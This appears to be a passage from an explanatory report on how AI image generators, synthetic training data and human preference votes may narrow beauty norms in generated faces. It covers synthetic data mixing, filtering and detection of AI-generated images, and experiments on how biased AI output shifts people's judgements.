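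Real people may disagree more. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Personal rather than shared taste accounted for 40 per cent of the women's taste in faces and 75 per cent of their taste in art. People from different cultures also agree to some degree. *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences* reports a correlation of 0.62 between the ratings of African and Scottish observers, with more agreement about Scottish faces (0.75) than African ones (0.49).

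Faces are a harder case for this method than abstract art. In Falahati and colleagues' simulations, two preferences that were too similar produced a single compromise between them, and the same could happen with faces if most people's favourites are variations on a shared ideal.

### Choosing fresh images to protect rare looks

A developer can also protect rare looks directly, by deciding which fresh images to collect. Wei and colleagues turn this into a cost calculation based on the minimum share that mixing guarantees. When the features simply record which class a picture belongs to, a look keeps a share of at least θ if

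its share of the reference data ≥ θ / (1 − η)

For example, if half the training images are synthetic, women over 60 would have to make up 20 per cent of the fresh photographs to stay at 10 per cent or more of the generator's faces. This minimum doesn't depend on the conservative stability condition, but it does assume that the generator reproduces its training mix accurately.

In their test, Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 per cent or more each. They assigned an invented cost of 25 to 30 units to each picture of these classes and 1 unit to each picture of an aeroplane or car, and a computer searched for the mix with the lowest total cost that met this target.

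| Fresh images | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Protected classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| Evenly balanced | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Designed | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The designed mix cost about a third less than the evenly balanced mix that also met the target. Almost all of that cost was for the protected classes. Guaranteeing each protected class 8 per cent of 5,000 images takes 400 fresh pictures per class, whatever the rest of the mix, and these pictures cost 44,000 units in total. A higher synthetic share therefore saves money only by replacing fresh pictures of the other classes, which are cheap.

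The method has a drawback for anyone who wants to preserve variety in general. Its most efficient mix contained no fresh images of birds, cats, deer or dogs, because nobody had asked to protect them. A developer who used this method for faces would need a list of the looks worth keeping, and a rare look missing from the list could lose its only source of fresh examples.

Imperfect learning is another problem. Wei and colleagues tried to keep world news at 15 per cent of GPT-2's output. They raised the target in the calculation to 40 per cent to allow for the model's errors, but still got only 14 per cent.

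The guarantee also covers only training on the mixed images. If a developer later tunes the generator with a reward model that scores older faces lower, the share of older faces in the output can fall below the minimum, even if the photographs include plenty of older people.

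## Whether generated images and changed tastes return to training

The share of synthetic images in training data depends on how many generated pictures are online, how many of them developers collect, and how many they remove before training. Theories of recursive training take this share as given. A change in viewers' taste would reach training through their votes on images.

### How many online images are generated

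The best web-wide measurements cover only text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from a sample of more than 5 million webpages that nearly 25 per cent contained AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was much lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Pew Research Center also left images out of its 2026 count of AI-written pages. There seems to be no comparable figure for images across the web, so the available figures are for individual sites.

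The highest figure comes from a stock library. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports counts by the blogger Robert Kneschke, who found 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5 per cent of the total. By April 2025 there were 313 million, almost half the total. These counts measure what is for sale, not what people see. Portraits take much less work to generate than to photograph, and many of the generated ones may never sell.

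*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only about half of those were labelled. On Instagram, only 13 of the top posts contained any. More than 80 per cent of the AI content looked photographic. The hashtags covered politics and broad topics such as health and history, so the figures may not hold for fashion or make-up.

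*Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified 12.3 per cent of the images in posts about the US election on X as AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared such images supplied 80 per cent of them. On Reddit, AI-generated images made up less than 0.5 per cent of image posts through late 2023, according to crowdsourced data cited in *Machines in the Crowd* (2025). The sites and methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but the figures show that the share of AI-generated images a developer collects depends heavily on the source.

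Search engines may also add images they generate themselves. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews AI-Generated Images Coming Back*, reports that Google announced in July 2026 images generated on the fly within search results, paused the test in August after some controversy, and seemed to be restoring it for some users in November. Such images could affect viewers even if no crawler collects them.

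### Generated images in training sets

Some generated pictures entered training data early. Alemohammad and colleagues searched LAION-5B, released in 2022, and found pictures by StyleGAN, DALL-E and other early models. These few examples don't show how many there were, but the share was probably small because LAION released the dataset before Stable Diffusion and Midjourney opened to the public.

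Adobe told Bloomberg in 2024 that about 5 per cent of the images used to train its image generator, Firefly, came from other AI tools. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock.

JourneyDB, a public dataset from 2023, contains more than four million Midjourney pictures that users had chosen to enlarge. It is a real instance of the selection that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. The research model Show-o was trained partly on it. Training on this dataset exposes a model to both Midjourney's style and its users' taste.

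Most disclosures are vaguer. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have become cautious about revealing their training data. They quote the description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". "Synthetic" can also cover very different things. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists synthetic sources for the first stage of training, but these include clean lettering that ordinary software placed on varied backgrounds. Such pictures teach a generator to render text and have no bearing on faces.

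### What developers remove, and what they put back

Several developers now try to keep other generators' images out of their training data. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that the teams behind Z-Image, Wan-Image and FireRed-Image-Edit each use a classifier to detect AI-generated images. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 team goes further and drops an entire source once its share of AI images passes a set limit, reasoning that a classifier would miss some of the AI images in such a source.

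Meituan's developers found that even a small fraction of AI images in the training data gave their generator's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture (*LongCat-Image Technical Report*, 2025). It also made training settle early on a narrow range of results, which limited how realistic the pictures could later become. The team therefore built a detector and used it to remove AI images from the collection, which ended up at 1.2 billion samples.

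But the team brought generated images back at later stages. In the final round of ordinary training, it used hundreds of thousands of pictures, some photographs and some synthetic images that experts had picked by hand. The developers say that the consistent style of the synthetic pictures helped the model move quickly towards what people prefer. The share of synthetic images in the whole collection is therefore a poor guide to their influence, because a small, carefully chosen set can matter a great deal if the model sees it last.

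The report is inconsistent about the middle stage. It says that the team excluded all AI-generated images, but also that it added a low proportion of them to cover rare subjects and styles. Perhaps the exclusion applied only to images collected from outside. To make its own images, the team trained small add-on models on the few examples it had. Synthetic data used this way can protect variety instead of reducing it. A developer could do the same for deeply lined or scarred faces, although an add-on trained on a handful of people may keep generating images of those people.

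The company MOSI.AI describes a different approach in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). Its developers started with about 5 billion images from public datasets, including a cleaned version of LAION's, and removed duplicates and AI-generated images, which left about 3 billion. They don't say how many of the 2 billion were AI-generated. Their counts by source give only a hint:

| Source | Records received | Share kept |
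|---|---|---|
| ReLAION (web images) | 1.95 billion | 61% |
| DataComp (web images) | 291 million | 57% |
| Megalith (Flickr photographs) | 8.6 million | 95% |
| CommonCatalog (Flickr photographs) | 7.9 million | 99% |

The web collections lost far more, which could mean that they held more generated pictures. But duplicates could account for most of the difference, because the same picture tends to appear on many websites.

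The MOSI.AI team applied no further filters at this stage. In an early experiment, it had also removed images for flaws such as small size, darkness, excessive colour or watermarks, which cut about 1.18 billion images to 513 million. The model trained on the smaller set did worse on three of four benchmarks and about the same on the fourth. The team now keeps flawed pictures and describes the flaws, such as a blurry face, in the captions. Meituan's team discards images that score below 4.5 on LAION's aesthetic predictor. Keeping imperfect pictures should preserve more snapshots of ordinary people, but neither team tested the effect on faces.

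### How well detection works

Removing generated images from training data works only as well as the detector used to find them. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 600 generated or edited images that had circulated as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten visual detectors did worse on this set than their average across eight other benchmarks. For 37 per cent of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors tested, including general-purpose models, answered "real".

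These cases are unusually hard because some are photographs with one small edit, and people had shared all of them as plausible evidence. Generated portraits in a web crawl may be easier to detect, and Yu and colleagues did not test the detectors that developers themselves use. People would be a poor substitute for detectors. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people sorting deliberately difficult pictures were right 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

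Even an imperfect detector can reduce the share of generated images considerably. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 collected images are generated, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly discarding 5 per cent of the real ones. The remaining 20 generated and 855 real images put the generated share at about 2.3 per cent, down from 10 per cent. Under Ferbach and colleagues' limit for users who choose from four pictures, a look could then become at most about 8 per cent more common than in the fresh data, compared with 50 per cent without the detector.

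But the images that get through are the ones that look most like photographs, so a filter may remove waxy faces and keep flawless ones with believable skin. Meituan's team also used its detector as a reward during tuning, so the generator learned to make pictures that the detector classifies as real. If other detectors rely on similar clues, the next developer will find these pictures harder to filter out.

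Generated images can return to training data, but less readily than the figures from stock libraries suggest. Developers who publish their methods mostly try to remove AI images that get in by accident, and the ones they add on purpose are few and hand-picked. Companies that don't publish their methods may do otherwise.

### Votes on generated pictures

Generators influence preference data much more directly, because people vote mostly on generated pictures and can choose only from the ones they are shown. If a generator rarely draws a woman over 60 for the prompt "a lawyer", voters rarely get the chance to choose one.

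Meituan, for example, used annotators' scores to tune its image generator. The generator made six pictures for each prompt, and annotators scored each one from 1 to 5. The team discarded pictures that scored 3, paired those that scored 4 or 5 with those that scored 1 or 2, and trained the generator to favour the higher-scoring picture in each pair. If all six faces look much alike, the scores will depend on hands or lighting and contain almost no information about other kinds of face. Tuning on those scores couldn't widen the range of faces, though it wouldn't necessarily narrow it.

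Taste formed by generated images also influences which photographs some developers keep. In 2025, Meituan's team removed other generators' pictures from its data but selected photographs using LAION's aesthetic predictor, which draws on AI enthusiasts' ratings of generated pictures.

None of this shows that anyone's taste has changed, and a change could affect training only if developers collected new votes. Developers often reuse old ones instead. *FestDPO*, from 2026, still relies on the Pick-a-Pic votes, most of which date from 2023. Old votes record only the tastes people had when they voted, so reusing them may keep a narrow standard in place but can't bring later changes in taste into training.

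Mannering and colleagues give an example of such old preferences lasting. They took an attractive face generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and had GPT Image 2 (2026) redraw a blurred copy of it as an unattractive face. PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older generator's picture higher, despite its visible flaws. This is a single pair, chosen to illustrate the point.

Preference data from successive years exist, since Arena keeps collecting votes and HPD has public collections from 2023 and 2025. But the images and voters also changed, as did HPD's instructions, so a difference in the votes needn't reflect a change in taste. The before-and-after test that Boothroyd and colleagues ran on body size is closer to what is needed, but its participants saw photographs of women for a few minutes rather than generated faces for months.

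### A biased model and the people who used it

The closest direct evidence for this kind of loop comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Its experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, tracked a bias as it passed from people to a model and then to other people.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups. It answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

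The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it learned a 3-point bias. When they used random answers with the same small bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the pictures don't help predict the answer, the best strategy is to always guess the more common one. Votes on faces are noisy too, and a reward model turns a 60–40 split into a consistent preference.

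New participants then did the task with the network's help. For each group of faces, they gave an answer first, then saw the network's and could change theirs. The first answer matters because they couldn't have copied it from the network. Over 300 trials, these first answers drifted towards the network's bias. In other versions, the answers shown to participants came from people who had seen the original participants' responses, or the researchers lied about the source.

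| Where the answers came from | What participants were told | Participants' own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | another person | rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | another person | averaged 51.5%, with no significant rise |

The network influenced participants more than other people did, partly because it was more biased (it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for people) and partly because participants trusted it more. Participants changed their answer about 32 per cent of the time when they believed a differing answer came from an AI, whether it really came from the network or from a person. When they believed it came from a person, they changed theirs 17 per cent of the time if it was really the network's and 11 per cent if it was really a person's.

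On average, participants answered "more sad" 6.4 points more often with the network than before. One trip from people through the network and back therefore roughly doubled the original 3-point bias. The bias would keep growing if every trip did that, but the researchers did not train a second network on the new answers to test this. The original bias was also unstable, falling from nearly 7 points in the first block of trials to under 2 in the rest as people got used to the task.

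A second experiment suggests a weaker influence. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots were moving right, and worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and participants' own estimates shifted by about 2 points, or 8 per cent of the algorithm's error. In a follow-up with longer exposure, participants' estimates were 5 points too high. People also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them. The effect isn't specific to errors. People learn from a machine they think is competent, and an accurate algorithm improved their estimates.

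### The financial managers

In the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot prompted a real image generator, Stable Diffusion, with "A color photo of a financial manager, headshot, high-quality". White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures, whereas men of all races made up 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States.

One hundred people took part. In each of 100 trials, they saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. A control group looked at fractals (abstract patterns) instead.

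Participants chose a White man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the generated managers and 38.2 per cent after. In the control group, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The groups' changes differed significantly (p = 0.02), with a moderate effect size (d = 0.46). Glickman and Sharot found the same in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

The experiment shows that pictures from a popular generator can change which faces people pick from a row of real ones. The participants knew the pictures were AI-generated, which is more evidence that a label doesn't cancel the effect.

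However, the study did not test judgments of beauty. The researchers deliberately matched the six faces for attractiveness so that looks couldn't influence the choice. They also asked a factual question, about who tends to hold a certain job. Someone who believes that an AI was trained on pictures of many financial managers could reasonably learn from it. It is less clear that people would defer to an AI about whom they find attractive. That question has no correct answer, so a "bias" could only mean a departure from earlier taste.

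Because the control images were fractals, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the generator from that of a skewed selection. Ordinary photographs in which 85 per cent of the managers were White men might have had the same effect. Participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, since they answered the same question straight after seeing pictures labelled as financial managers. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the change lasts.

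### Dislike of the AI look

People may get tired of generated faces or come to avoid them. In October 2025 Pinterest began letting users see fewer AI-generated pictures in some categories, including beauty and fashion, which suggests that some users wanted this. Developers are responding to the same complaint. Meituan's detector reward and the "visual naturalness" reward in *WeLM-Image* both discourage the plastic look.

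Objections to the AI look are mainly about texture. A generator can learn to draw pores and stray hairs while keeping the same jaw, nose and age. In Alvero and colleagues' study, raters could usually tell generated faces from photographs but still found the generated ones more attractive, and this gap in human ratings was not clearly smaller for the newest generators. Dislike of the AI look therefore seems more likely to change how generated skin looks than which faces appear. More realistic skin could even strengthen the effect on viewers, who may compare themselves more readily with a flawless face that looks real.

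### Personalised models

A generator tuned to each user would no longer have to suit one average taste. Midjourney has moved furthest in this direction. The company builds a personal profile from each user's ratings of a series of pictures, and its generator has applied that profile by default since version 7, released in April 2025.

Personalisation could respond to the individual part of people's taste in faces (40 per cent in Leder and colleagues' study) but would not change the shared part, so most users' profiles might still favour fairly similar people. Users also build their profiles from generated pictures, which limits what they can ask for, as it does for other voters.

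The model by Wei and colleagues helps explain how personal generators complicate this. If a user's taste drifts towards what the generator shows, a personal generator creates a separate loop for each person. Different users could settle on different looks, so the population would stay varied while each person saw less variety. Whether that counts as a narrower norm depends on whether people learn what is attractive mainly from their own pictures or from those others post.

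### Deliberately varied defaults

Developers can also change how a generator draws people when the prompt doesn't describe them. In July 2022, OpenAI adjusted DALL-E 2 to show people of more varied backgrounds. In its own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included diverse people after the change. Google also tried to vary the people Gemini drew, but it suspended the model's pictures of people in February 2024 after Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Both cases concerned race and gender, but they show that a developer can change the default quickly, and that a crude rule will add variety where it doesn't belong.

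Prompt rewriting in current systems is a convenient place to do this. In MOSS-Image, a language model expands a request of even a few words into a detailed description before generating the image, and Meituan's system also rewrites short prompts. The language model could be instructed to vary age, build and facial features unless the user or the historical setting determines them. MOSI.AI designed MOSS-Image's rewriting step for the text and layout of posters, infographics and app screens, so it is evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show that anyone uses it to vary faces.

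A varied description helps only if the generator follows it. Heavy tuning on HPSv2.1 made PixArt-α draw attractive people even when the prompt described an unattractive face. A generator tuned this way could also ignore wrinkles or a double chin that a language model has added to the prompt.
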